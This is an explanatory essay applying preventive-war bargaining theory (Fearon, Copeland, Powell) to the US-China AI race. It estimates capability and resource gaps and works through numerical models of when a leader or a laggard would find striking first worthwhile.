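# Whether the Leader or the Laggard in an AI Race Is More Likely to Strike First

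## What do "leader", "laggard" and "striking first" mean here?

The United States and China are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). Some strategists expect that the first state to control AI far better than humans at most mental work would gain lasting dominance over all others. That expectation could make the competition violent, because a state that holds it might risk a great deal to stop a rival from getting such AI first.

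The simplest case involves two nuclear-armed states, one of them some months ahead in AI. Each has hackers, agents and missiles that could damage the other's programme. Both may conclude that they have only those months to act, the state behind to prevent the lead from becoming permanent and the state ahead to use it before it disappears. Political scientists have long studied wars that begin because a state expects its position to worsen, and their theory can be used to compare these two incentives.

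### The two sides and the prize

The leader is the actor with the most advanced AI capabilities at a given time. The laggard is a rival that is behind but still strong enough to attack or sabotage the leader. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to model a similar contest between a "Frontrunner" and a "Laggard" with a capability gap between them, but the players can only choose to race or pause.

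Most current estimates put the United States several months ahead of China. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that leading Chinese models performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. A later article, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, cites the research group Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months, and gives perhaps nine if American firms stop Chinese developers from training on the output of American models. Stanford University's AI Index, however, describes the gap as "effectively closed". Its figures, reported in Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*, put the top American model 2.7% ahead in March 2026, after the two countries had traded the lead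 several times since early 2025. Some of these figures measure time and others measure scores, and they differ enough that two governments could read them and disagree about how large the lead is.

In the United States, companies build most of these systems, but a rival may see little difference between a company and its government. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research on how Chinese military analysts reacted to AlphaGo, the program with which the British-American firm DeepMind surpassed human players at Go. The analysts treated the firm's abilities as an extension of American state power.

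The prize in the race is superintelligence, which nobody has built yet. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines it as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A lead of a few months would hardly matter with most technologies, but in AI it might grow into a large one, because capable AI can help build its own successors. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts. More than half thought there was at least an even chance that technology would advance over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks.

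At the end of such a process, the leader would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the first explicit definition in 2014, as technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, a reference entry, adds that the threshold depends on the situation. A technology that would have conquered the world of the year 1000 might not be enough today, and dominating rivals may take much more than being able to destroy them. Patell and Guest's definition includes duration, requiring that the holder can secure its preferred outcomes across all levers of power and sustain that position indefinitely. Duration matters because a rival that expects the advantage to pass has less reason to fight than one that expects it to last.

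It is far from clear that AI can confer such an advantage. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) suggests that a rival whose AI is only slightly behind might be able to deny the leader that advantage. Still, believing in the danger is enough to tempt a government to attack, even if the belief is wrong.

### What counts as a strike

Striking first means committing the first hostile act meant to stop a rival's AI progress or to subdue the rival. Racing faster is not a strike, even if the rival finds it threatening. Stealing a model is not a strike either, because it spreads progress instead of stopping it. Refusing to sell a rival advanced chips is also excluded, because it withholds goods without damaging anything.

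The acts that count as striking first range from the barely noticeable to the catastrophic. Covert cyber sabotage is at the mild end. An intruder might corrupt the software behind a training run, the long computation that produces a model, and the victim's engineers might mistake the result for an ordinary fault. Physical sabotage, such as cutting a data centre's power or wrecking its cooling, is harder to mistake for an accident. Open attacks on data centres with missiles, drones or bombs are more severe still. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to answer any bid for AI dominance with measures from across this range. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction.

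Attacks on data centres have already happened, though not over AI. In March 2026 Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry's vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). The disruption stayed local because cloud companies spread their work over many buildings. But more than six months later, a site in Abu Dhabi and another in Bahrain were still mostly offline, according to *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times. AI data centres tend to be far larger than the cloud facilities Iran hit, which makes them easier targets, and each gigawatt of capacity costs at least $50 billion, according to the same report. The strikes are good evidence that drones can disable a data centre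 for months. They are almost no evidence about whether a state would start a war to do so, because Iran was retaliating in a war that the United States and Israel had started the day before.

Coercion and disarmament are the most extreme forms of strike, and only a leader with very advanced AI could carry them out. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of superiority that would make them possible. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could, for instance, threaten to destroy a rival's critical infrastructure with an AI-designed cyberweapon, but the rival's nuclear deterrent would stay intact. With a "strategic monopoly", it could also remove the deterrent, by locating submarines and mobile missile launchers or by building defences that no missile could penetrate. The rival would then have lost its second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear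 attack. Both sides can use the milder forms of strike. A leader can sabotage a laggard that is catching up, using the same tools that the laggard would use against it.

### Preventive and pre-emptive attack

A state makes a preventive attack because it expects to be weaker later, even though it does not expect to be attacked soon. It makes a pre-emptive attack because it believes the other side is about to attack, perhaps within days. Writers on AI do not always distinguish the two. For example, Oscar Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* uses "pre-emptive war" for a war to stop a rival from reaching superintelligence, which would be preventive by these definitions.

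The political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, illustrates pre-emption with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than fight a duel. With no sheriff in town, neither can trust a promise of peace. States face this problem acutely when attacking first brings a large military advantage. If moving first raises a side's chance of victory by more than the combined costs of war to both sides, measured on the same scale, no peaceful arrangement can hold without an outside enforcer. Fearon thought such extreme cases were rare, and that preventive motives were more common and important than pre-emptive ones.

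An AI race could involve both preventive and pre-emptive motives. Suppose the laggard prepares a preventive attack on the leader's data centres, and the leader finds out and attacks the laggard's launch sites. The leader would have struck first, pre-emptively, even though the conflict began with the laggard's fear of decline.

### Why rational states should be able to avoid war

Fearon's article showed that wars over shifts in power need explaining. War destroys lives and wealth, so whatever settlement follows, both sides would have been better off agreeing to it without fighting. An explanation has to show what prevented them from doing so.

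In Delaney's version, the imaginary country Strongland has an 80% chance of winning a war against Weakville. If the prize is worth 100 and fighting would cost each side 10, Strongland can expect 70 from war (80 minus 10) and Weakville can expect 10 (20 minus 10). If Weakville instead hands over 80 and keeps 20, each side gets 10 more than it could expect from war. Both sides do better than war under any division that gives Strongland between 70 and 90. In Fearon's general form, both sides prefer to war any division that gives the first state between *p* − *c*₁ and *p* + *c*₂, where *p* is the first state's chance of victory and *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the two sides' costs of war as shares of the prize. The width of this range is the total cost of the war. Two nuclear powers could lose almost everything in a war, so they ought to have a great deal of room for a deal.

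The result assumes that states do not prefer an all-or-nothing bet to a sure share, and that the prize can be divided. Fearon did not find indivisible prizes a convincing general explanation of war, because states can usually pay each other in money or link one dispute to another. He gave more weight to private information and commitment problems.

A state has private information when it knows something about its own strength or resolve that its opponent does not. If Weakville, from the earlier example, has a secret weapon, it might rate its chances at 50%, while Strongland, unaware of the weapon, still rates its own at 80%. Weakville will now accept no less than 40 and Strongland no less than 70, which adds up to more than there is to divide. Talking may not help, because each side gains by exaggerating its strength and knows that the other does too. In 1904 Russia's leaders were almost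 certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at even, provided that Japan attacked at once. Japan could not convince Russia that the odds were so close, because the Russians had no reason to believe boasts about the Japanese army, and revealing the war plan would have ruined it.

States could easily make this kind of error about AI. Satellites can find data centres and give a fair idea of their capacity, as Delaney notes, but they cannot show which algorithms run inside, and developers may keep their best models to themselves. Rendall and colleagues add that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its opponent's hackers had already compromised its systems.

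### Why a promise may not survive a shift in power

The other obstacle, a commitment problem, remains even when nobody is hiding anything. In a power shift, it means that the side growing stronger cannot make a binding promise not to exploit its strength later.

Suppose Strongland and Weakville agree that Strongland would have an 80% chance of winning a war today, and that within a year it will have AI that makes its victory certain. Both would prefer a permanent 80/20 split to war, and Strongland can offer it sincerely. But in a year Weakville would gain nothing by fighting and would still suffer the losses of war, so it would have to accept any terms, and Strongland would have every reason to demand new ones. Because Weakville can foresee this, it can rely only on the concessions it receives this year. Even the whole prize for a single year may be worth less to it than a one-in-five chance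 of keeping the prize for good, and if so, it attacks now. In general, this motive for war requires roughly that the expected fall in a state's power be large relative to the losses it would suffer by fighting. Powell (2006) traced several apparently different commitment problems to the same root, large and rapid shifts in power.

In this account, the declining side fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it never expects the rival to attack. Fearon's example is 1914, when German and Austrian leaders watched Russia's army grow. A Russian promise to leave the Balkans alone might have reassured them, but it was so clearly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. Fearon did not claim that this reasoning alone caused the First World War, only that it made Berlin more willing to risk it.

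When states keep ordinary treaties, they do so partly because other states would cut back trade and military cooperation with a state that broke one. Delaney argues that a decisive strategic advantage removes even this modest check. By definition, the rest of the world cannot meaningfully constrain a state with such an advantage, so no one could hold it to treaties it had signed earlier. Other countries would depend on its goodwill to keep their sovereignty. Delaney thinks that if a rival with superintelligence could guarantee that it would share the economic gains and leave other countries alone, accepting its success would be far better than risking nuclear war. On this argument, the laggard has a reason to attack because it has no such guarantee.

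The strength of this argument depends on how likely superintelligence is to produce a decisive advantage. Delaney puts the chance above 50% if one country develops it alone. A reader who had looked into the same question replied that it was below 10%. If the lower figure is right, the promise is still imperfect, but the laggard takes a much smaller risk by staying at peace.

Patell and Guest point out that a state's aims can change as its government and the people in it change, whereas Fearon's model treats those aims as fixed. A rival may suspect that leaders who sincerely want restraint today will want something else once domination is within reach. Money offered as a pledge has a similar weakness, because a sum that looks enormous now might be trivial to a country whose economy AI had transformed.

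A leader that expects the laggard to overtake it can face the same problem, because it may have no better assurance that the laggard would keep its word afterwards. By Fearon's reasoning, whichever side expects to decline has a motive for a preventive attack, and a state that is ahead today can still expect to decline.

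## Which side is the declining one?

The side that expects to decline is the one with a motive for a preventive attack. To identify the likely attacker, how each side expects the gap to change therefore matters more than how large the gap is today.

### Copeland's strong but declining state

The political scientist Dale Copeland built a theory of great-power war on this idea in *The Origins of Major War* (2000). He wanted it to replace hegemonic stability theory, among other accounts. Supporters of that theory think the danger is greatest when a challenger has nearly caught up with the leading state and attacks to win the status it thinks it deserves. Copeland objects that a state has no reason to attack while it is still rising, because it can get what it wants, whether safety or prestige, more easily by waiting.

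Copeland argues that the state most likely to start a major war is a dominant military power that has begun to decline. Germany is his main modern case. By one estimate he cites, it was almost as powerful in 1914 as Britain, France and Russia combined, but in both world wars its leaders went to war only after they saw that it was declining. He finds that a declining great power also brought on the seven major wars before 1900. These cases are good evidence about who starts major wars, but weaker evidence about how often decline leads to war. The Soviet Union, for example, declined in the late 1980s without attacking anyone.

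In Copeland's theory, how strong a declining state must be to attack depends on the number of great powers. If there are several, it needs marked military superiority, because it may have to fight a coalition. If there are only two, it can attack when it is roughly equal to its rival, and sometimes even when it is weaker. So if only the United States and China count in the AI race, either could be the attacker.

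Copeland also separates military power from economic power and from potential power, the resources, such as population and territory, that a state can later turn into wealth and weapons. A state with the best army but a smaller economy and fewer resources than its rival has the most to fear, because the rival can outbuild it. Copeland argues that war becomes more likely when a state's leaders see its coming decline as deep and inevitable.

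In an AI race, a country's current models resemble present power, and the chips, electricity, money and engineers it will use to build later models resemble potential power. The comparison is imperfect because AI might itself speed up the conversion of potential power into present power.

### The gap in models

The figure that comes closest to measuring the national gap is from Epoch AI, which combines scores on many tests into a single index. Every model at the top of that index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen.

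Other widely quoted figures are narrower in scope. Epoch AI also found that open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to run, have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. That figure doesn't measure the gap between countries, because Google and OpenAI have released open-weight models and Alibaba keeps some of its models closed. The UK AI Security Institute's estimate of four to seven months covers only Chinese open-weight models, not closed ones. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Epoch AI's Alexander Barry compared open-weight and closed models only on cyber skills and found the Chinese model GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. Tom's Hardware reports the same figure as GLM-5.3's overall gap, but the figure probably describes only hacking ability.

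The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 on nine benchmarks in fields from mathematics to cybersecurity, including two that the developer could not have trained on. CAISI estimated that the model was about eight months behind the leading American models, while DeepSeek had presented it as roughly level with them.

The answer also depends on the skill tested. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the best American models at designing the visible parts of websites. Until then, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates of a six-to-twelve-month lead. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 was far behind the best American models at hacking. Asked to exploit 41 flaws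 in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the strongest models did so 20 times on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, and the best American models completed 28.5. A government worried about cyber sabotage would care more about the hacking results than about web design.

### The gap in resources

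American companies have far more money and computing power than Chinese ones. Private AI investment in the United States reached $285.9 billion in 2025, more than 20 times China's disclosed total, according to Stanford figures in Business Today. The comparison excludes much of China's state funding.

Computing power is harder to compare, because estimates for single models do not add up to a national total. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that the American company xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. The Chinese company Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴, roughly 1/86 as many, to train Kimi K2.5, released six months later. The two models scored almost the same on Epoch AI's index. A country with much less computing power can therefore still reach a given level soon after the leader, though this does not show that it could get there first.

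American export controls bar China from buying the most advanced chips and the machines that make them. The US government has also tightened the rules on data centres elsewhere in Asia that rent computing power to Chinese firms. Tom's Hardware reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu has allegedly delayed releases as a result, and that DeepSeek is moving to chips made by Huawei. In 2024 Situational Awareness, an essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, estimated that an earlier Huawei chip was two to three times worse per dollar than an equivalent Nvidia chip.

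China looks stronger in electricity. Aschenbrenner wrote that over the previous decade it had built roughly as much new generating capacity as the United States has in total, while American capacity stayed almost flat. He expected power and construction, more than chips, to limit the largest future data centres. If he is right, China's chip shortage could matter less over time, and the American power shortage could matter more.

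### If AI speeds up AI research

If the leader's models begin to do much of the work of building their successors, better models will arrive sooner and do more of the next round of research. The leader gets this help first, so the gap widens and the laggard becomes the declining side. Aschenbrenner thinks that if this happens quickly, a lead of only months could be decisive, because those months could separate roughly human-level AI from far superior AI.

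The laggard could decline even if it stayed exactly six months behind, because the same lag means a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a six-month lag is now a gap of about seven points. If progress became five times faster for both sides, the same lag would be a gap of 35 points.

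The evidence that such a feedback loop has begun comes mostly from the companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese developers have all said that their models are speeding up their research, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. Rendall and colleagues think the first stages are arguably visible in the work coding agents now do for AI engineers. But if Chinese developers benefit too, a loop could help the laggard as well as the leader. Sceptics also point out that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change much.

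The history of the gap is limited evidence for the loop. CAISI describes a widening gap, but The Decoder notes that the independent firm Artificial Analysis finds it roughly constant. The Decoder also suspects CAISI of having a political agenda. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* calls it puzzling that American companies cannot pull away despite their large lead in resources. If the loop were already strong, it should have helped them do so. However, a steady gap is poor evidence against a future loop, because the effect might appear only when AI can do most of the research without human help.

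### If the laggard catches up

The leader becomes the declining side if its advantage leaks to its rival. This can happen through distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a better one. In September 2026 the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models in this way, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Several leading Chinese labs deny that distillation explains their progress. Aschenbrenner worried more about theft. A state that stole the trained parameters of an AI able to do AI research could start its own feedback loop without first building such a system.

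Cheaper methods can also close the gap, and some trends suggest it is narrowing. The UK AI Security Institute had put the gap at six to ten months for most of 2025, before it reported four to seven months, according to NDTV. On the LiveBench benchmark, the best Chinese model trailed by 15% early in 2026, 9% in May and 3% after DeepSeek's September release, according to Bloomberg Intelligence figures in The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026).

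LiveBench may make the gap look smaller than it is, because the leading models score above 80 and have little room to differ. Only three of its top 15 models were Chinese. On Artificial Analysis's index, Kimi K3 fell from third in the world in July to ninth by mid-September, after American companies released newer models. Tom's Hardware later reported that the best American model scored 65 on that index and the best Chinese one scored 47, although Artificial Analysis had just added tests on which Chinese models do worse.

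Copying the leader's secrets can also bring a rival level with it, but not ahead. To pull ahead, the rival would have to outbuild or out-research the leader as well. The laggard in a widening race faces a worse prospect, because no similar limit applies to how far behind it can fall.

### One gap, two forecasts

Today's gap does little to settle which side is declining. Suppose the leader is six months ahead, with capability measured in months of progress at today's pace. One forecast is that AI tools double the leader's pace while the laggard's stays the same, so the gap widens. Another is that the leader's pace stays the same and copying doubles the laggard's pace until it catches up.

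| Forecast | Lead today | After six months | After a year | Declining side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI doubles the leader's pace | 6 | 12 | 18 | Laggard |
| Copying doubles the laggard's pace | 6 | 0 | 0 | Leader |

An analyst would measure a six-month gap today whether the leader or the laggard is about to speed up. If the leader speeds up, the laggard has a reason to act now, because it will fall further behind over the year. If the laggard speeds up, the leader has a reason to act now, because its advantage will shrink.

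No published measurement shows which forecast is right. Since 2023 the gap has ranged from four to fourteen months, so an official could find support for either forecast. Beijing could believe the leader will speed up while Washington believes the laggard will. Each would then see itself as the declining side, and at least one would be mistaken.

### When AI and overall power move in opposite directions

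Both governments could also be right that they are declining, if they are thinking about different kinds of power or different periods. For example, Beijing might fear the next two or three years, when the United States could gain as its AI pulls ahead, while Washington might fear losing ground later, as China turns its advantages in electricity and manufacturing into computing power. China already installs more industrial robots than any other country, according to the Stanford report.

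The resource figures fit this mixed forecast at least as well as they fit one in which the gap only widens or only closes. Under the mixed forecast, the two countries would also have their strongest motives to strike at different times. By Copeland's reasoning about rising states, the United States would do better to wait while its lead was growing and would have most reason to strike when that lead was near its peak. China would have most reason to strike early, before the American lead grew, even if it expected to be the stronger country in the long run.

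Whether the United States would ever become a declining side depends on what AI can do. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to bring automated factories as well as better weapons, which would let the leader outproduce its rival within a decade. In that case, China's power stations would not keep it from falling behind, and the laggard would be the only declining side. If AI confers a smaller or shorter advantage, China's industrial strength still matters, and the United States has reason to see its lead in AI as temporary.

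## How large, fast and lasting must a shift in power be before striking pays?

A side that expects to decline has a motive to attack, but war is expensive and the rising side can offer concessions to prevent it. Whether that motive is strong enough depends on how far, how fast and for how long the declining side expects to fall. Fearon used a simple mathematical model to work out when attacking is worthwhile, and Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) gives a more general condition that covers several kinds of war.

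### What the declining side compares

Suppose two states share a prize worth one unit every year, such as the income and influence that come with leading the world economy. Both value the future less than the present, so a unit next year is worth *d* units today, where *d* is between 0 and 1. If *d* is 0.9, a unit next year is worth 0.9 today, and a unit the year after is worth 0.81. The whole stream, including this year's unit, is worth 1/(1 − *d*) units today, or 10 when *d* is 0.9.

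The declining side would win a war today with probability *p*. From next year on, its chance will be lower by *D*. A war settles the matter for good, because the winner takes every prize from then on and the loser gets nothing. The declining side also pays a one-time cost *c* for fighting. Attacking today is therefore worth

*p*/(1 − *d*) − *c*.

The alternative is to accept whatever the rising side offers. This year the rising side can offer the entire unit. It cannot bind itself for later years, however, and once it is stronger it will offer only enough to stop the declining side from fighting. That amount is what a war would be worth to the declining side at its new, worse odds, (*p* − *D*)/(1 − *d*) − *c*. If this value is below zero, the declining side would not fight at all, and the rising side can keep everything. Peace is therefore worth at most

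1 + *d* × [the greater of 0 and (*p* − *D*)/(1 − *d*) − *c*].

As long as a later war would not have a negative value, attacking today is better than peace when

*p*/(1 − *d*) − *c* > 1 + *d* × [(*p* − *D*)/(1 − *d*) − *c*].

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *d* and collecting the terms gives

*dD* > (1 − *d*) × (1 − *p* + (1 − *d*)*c*),

and dividing by *d* gives the fall in the chance of victory above which an attack pays:

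*D* > ((1 − *d*)/*d*) × (1 − *p* + (1 − *d*)*c*).

Fearon's own inequality looks different because he wrote it in terms of the rising side's chances, but it is equivalent.

### How large the fall must be

If *d* is 0.9 and *c* is 1, a war costs the declining side one year's prize. A laggard with a 0.3 chance of winning can expect 2 from attacking today (3 minus 1). If its chance is about to drop by 0.1, peace is worth at most 1.9, so it attacks. If the drop is only 0.08, peace can be worth 2.08, so it does not. By the formula, the laggard attacks when the drop is larger than about 0.09.

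A leader with a 0.7 chance of winning attacks if it expects that chance to fall by more than about 0.04. A smaller drop is enough to make the leader attack than the laggard, because the rising side has less to offer the leader. Fighting would give the leader an average of 0.7 of each year's prize, before costs, so receiving the whole prize this year adds only 0.3. For the laggard, which has a 0.3 chance of winning, it adds 0.7.

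Both thresholds are low because the victor benefits forever, while the losses from war equal only a tenth of the total value of that stream of benefits. As those losses increase, the thresholds change slowly at first.

| Cost of war (*c*) | Smallest fall that makes a laggard attack | Smallest fall that makes a leader attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.039 |
| 1 | 0.089 | 0.044 |
| 2 | none is enough | 0.056 |
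| 4 | none is enough | 0.078 |
| 6 | none is enough | none is enough |

At a cost of 2, war is worth 1 to the laggard, which is no more than it could receive this year without fighting, so it would not attack even if it were certain to have nothing afterwards. The same is true of the leader at a cost of 6. At costs between 2 and 6, only a leader that expects to decline would attack, which agrees with Copeland's view that strong but declining states are the most dangerous.

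A real conflict between the United States and China could do far more damage than this, especially if it became nuclear. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Sabotaging a single training run might do the attacker little harm, at least if the victim did not retaliate. In the model, the choice of weapon therefore appears to matter as much as the size of the shift in power.

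### If the rising side has to share

Fearon assumed that the rising side makes all the offers, so it keeps everything the two sides save by not fighting. This makes war more likely. Powell started from the most that a rising side could credibly promise, which is this year's whole prize and, in later years, everything except what it could win by fighting. It would break any more generous promise.

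Suppose the rising side also pays a cost of 1 for war. On Powell's test, a laggard with a 0.3 chance of winning then attacks only if it expects that chance to fall by more than about 0.29, which is almost all of it. The leader's threshold rises from 0.04 to about 0.24. So if a laggard expects its chance to fall by 0.15, the outcome depends on which side would have the upper hand in later bargaining. The rising side could concede enough to keep the peace, but the laggard may doubt that it will.

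Under Powell's general condition, war follows when the rising side's gain in a single period, after discounting, is larger than what he calls the bargaining surplus. This is the part of the prize left over after each side has received what it could get by fighting. In this example the whole stream is worth 10 and war is worth 2 to the laggard and 6 to the leader, so the surplus is 2.

The same condition applies to pre-emptive attacks. A state that decides to keep negotiating gives its rival the chance to attack first, so its restraint shifts power towards the rival.

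### How fast it must come

In Fearon's version, a laggard attacks if its chance of winning will drop from 0.3 to 0.1 all at once next year, because attacking is worth 2 and peace at most 1.

If the drop is instead spread over ten years, at 0.02 a year, attacking today is still worth 2. Attacking next year, when the laggard's chance of winning is 0.28, would be worth 1.8, or 1.62 in today's terms. The rising side therefore has to offer only 0.38 of this year's prize to make waiting as good as fighting. It can offer 0.36 the next year and 0.34 the year after. By the tenth year the offer is down to 0.20, and after that the laggard gets nothing, because a war with a 0.1 chance of winning would be worth zero. The laggard ends up as weak as after a sudden fall, but it would not have done better by fighting in any year.

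Breaking a rapid fall into smaller steps does not prevent an attack if the steps follow each other quickly. If the fall of 0.2 came in twelve monthly steps, the rising side could hand over only a month's prize each month, roughly a twelfth of a unit. The value of war to the laggard would drop by about twice that much each month, so the laggard would still attack. The outcome depends on how much power shifts per year compared with how much the rising side can hand over per year. In this example, the limit is a shift of a little under 0.09 a year.

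A power shift caused by AI could fall on either side of such a limit. If a lead of a few months became overwhelming, as Aschenbrenner thinks possible, the shift would be far too fast to compensate. One of Delaney's readers expects a slower shift, in which even superintelligence looks mostly like a harmless commercial product and its military uses arrive gradually, as those of ordinary computers did. If he is right, the laggard might never face a year in which attacking looked better than accepting another small loss.

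Concessions can also produce sudden shifts, because some of the things states bargain over are sources of power. Powell discusses a model by Fearon in which one state gives another land, and each piece improves the recipient's chances in a war. If those chances change smoothly with the amount of land, the two states never fight, and the weaker one makes a long series of small concessions. But if one piece contains a mountain pass that sharply improves the odds, patient states may fight over it. Powell adds that if the model assumes war destroys a fixed share of everything, the jump must be fairly large to cause a war. Computing power could be divided into small amounts, like ordinary land, but the parameters of an AI system able to do AI research would be more like the pass, since a state either has them or does not.

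### If the lead is temporary

Now suppose the shift is temporary instead of permanent, and the laggard's chance of winning drops from 0.3 to 0.1 for one year before returning to 0.3. If the laggard can count on peace throughout, it might receive the whole prize this year and nothing next year, then return to a position worth 2. Together these are worth 2.62 today, more than the 2 it could expect from attacking, so it waits.

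The leader does have reason to attack in the middle year, when it has a 0.9 chance of winning and knows that the chance will return to 0.7. Attacking is worth 8 (9 minus 1), while peace is worth at most 6.4 (1 plus 0.9 × 6). The leader would attack even if it expected its chance of winning to fall by only 0.03. Under Powell's test, which lets the leader keep the later gains from peace, peace could be worth 8.2 and the leader would narrowly prefer it.

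If the laggard expects the leader to attack next year, waiting is worth at most 1 to it, because a war at odds of 0.1 is worth nothing. It would therefore attack this year, even though the lead would have lasted only twelve months. A temporary lead removes the laggard's motive to strike only if something other than the balance of power keeps the leader from attacking when its lead is largest.

### Fear of domination

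In these examples, the declining side fears losing its share of the prize. Fearon illustrates this with the 1991 war over Kuwait. The United States worried that if Iraq went on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it could use its control of oil to demand better terms. Even then, Iraq would not have invaded the United States.

With superintelligence, the winner might be able to end the loser's independence, a much greater loss than a share of the prize. The model can count this domination as a loss of 20 units, twice the value of the whole stream. A state that loses a war suffers this loss at once. If the shift is completed and leaves the laggard with no chance of winning, the laggard suffers it next year.

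If the laggard attacks now, it has a 0.7 chance of being dominated, for an expected loss of 14. If it waits, it is certain to be dominated, but a year later, for a loss of 18 in today's terms. Attacking is then worth −11 − *c* and peace is worth −17, so the laggard attacks if war costs less than 6. Without the fear of domination, that limit would be 2. The same fear would raise the limit from 6 to 18 for a leader that expected a complete reversal. However, a leader has less reason than a laggard to expect one, because copying alone cannot put its rival ahead.

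The laggard's extra willingness to fight depends on its being nearly certain that waiting ends in domination. If it puts the chance at 60%, its expected loss from waiting is only 10.8, less than the 14 it risks by fighting, so the fear of domination becomes a reason not to attack. In this example, the chance has to exceed about 78% for the fear to be a reason to attack. Delaney's estimate of the chance of a decisive advantage may not reach that level, and his sceptical reader's is far below it.

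This result assumes that losing means being dominated, but a failed act of sabotage might not lead to domination. If failure left the laggard no worse off than waiting, fear of domination would be a reason to try sabotage, because even a small chance of success would reduce the danger. So a laggard that would never risk a major war might still find sabotage attractive if it expected the leader not to retaliate severely.

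### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that both sides know the future balance of power. In practice, leaders have to believe a shift is coming before they act on it. Rendall and colleagues doubt that leaders would believe this, since policymakers with no experience of superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction. The researchers find it hard to imagine a state attacking a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. A state might also miss a shift because its rival was investing in secret.

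Victory in the model also lasts forever, but an attack on an AI programme may not have such a lasting effect. Data centres can be rebuilt, and engineers may survive with their knowledge. If victory secured the prize for only three years, it would be worth 2.71 units instead of 10. A laggard with a 0.3 chance of winning could then expect to gain 0.81 from a war, less than its cost of 1. Repeated strikes might extend the gain, but each would bring new costs and risks.

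The result also depends on how the cost of war is modeled. Powell notes that a one-time cost becomes trivial to very patient states. If *d* is 0.99 instead of 0.9, the laggard attacks over a fall of less than 0.01, which is hard to believe of any real government. Powell therefore prefers to assume that war destroys a fixed fraction *f* of all future prizes. Patient states then go to war when *D* × (1 − *f*) > *f*, where *D* is the size of the fall. If war destroys a tenth of everything, a fall of about 0.11 is enough, and if it destroys a fifth, the fall has to exceed 0.25. A laggard with only 0.3 to lose would never attack if war destroyed more than about 23% of the prize, and a leader with 0.7 to lose would not attack above about 41%. A war that destroyed half of everything would be irrational for either.

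States can also try to slow each other down without going to war. *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War? (2021)* adds trade barriers to the standard model. The barriers do not change how quickly power shifts, but they shrink the prize and so may reduce the declining side's incentive to fight. The paper contrasts them with "hassling", low-level harassment that does affect the shift. Export controls on advanced chips resemble both, because they restrict trade but aim to slow China's progress. The declining side may not need a war if it has such tools, though they may also give the rising side a grievance.

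Powell identifies two other causes of war that a simple model of two states leaves out. First, if winning a war helps a ruling faction stay in power, its leaders may fight even though the country would do better with a settlement. Second, a state might fight to escape the cost of deterrence, even if it expects no decline in its power. Spending 0.1 a year on arms forever costs 1 unit in today's terms when *d* is 0.9, as much as the war costs in the main example.

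Scholars also disagree about how important preventive motives have been historically. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who thought that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon also cites the political scientist Jack Levy, who argues that such motives are rarely enough to cause a war by themselves. The thresholds are therefore more useful for comparing leaders with laggards than for predicting when a war will start.

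### RAND's models of the AI race

The American research organisation RAND has published several game-theory models of the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Not all of them include an option to attack.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that pays less attention to risk. Exactly one country gets AGI first and receives the larger payoff, but the other also benefits as the technology spreads. If either country accelerates, both incur an extra penalty from risks such as misuse or loss of control. Conflict between great powers is one of these risks, but neither country can choose it as a strategy.

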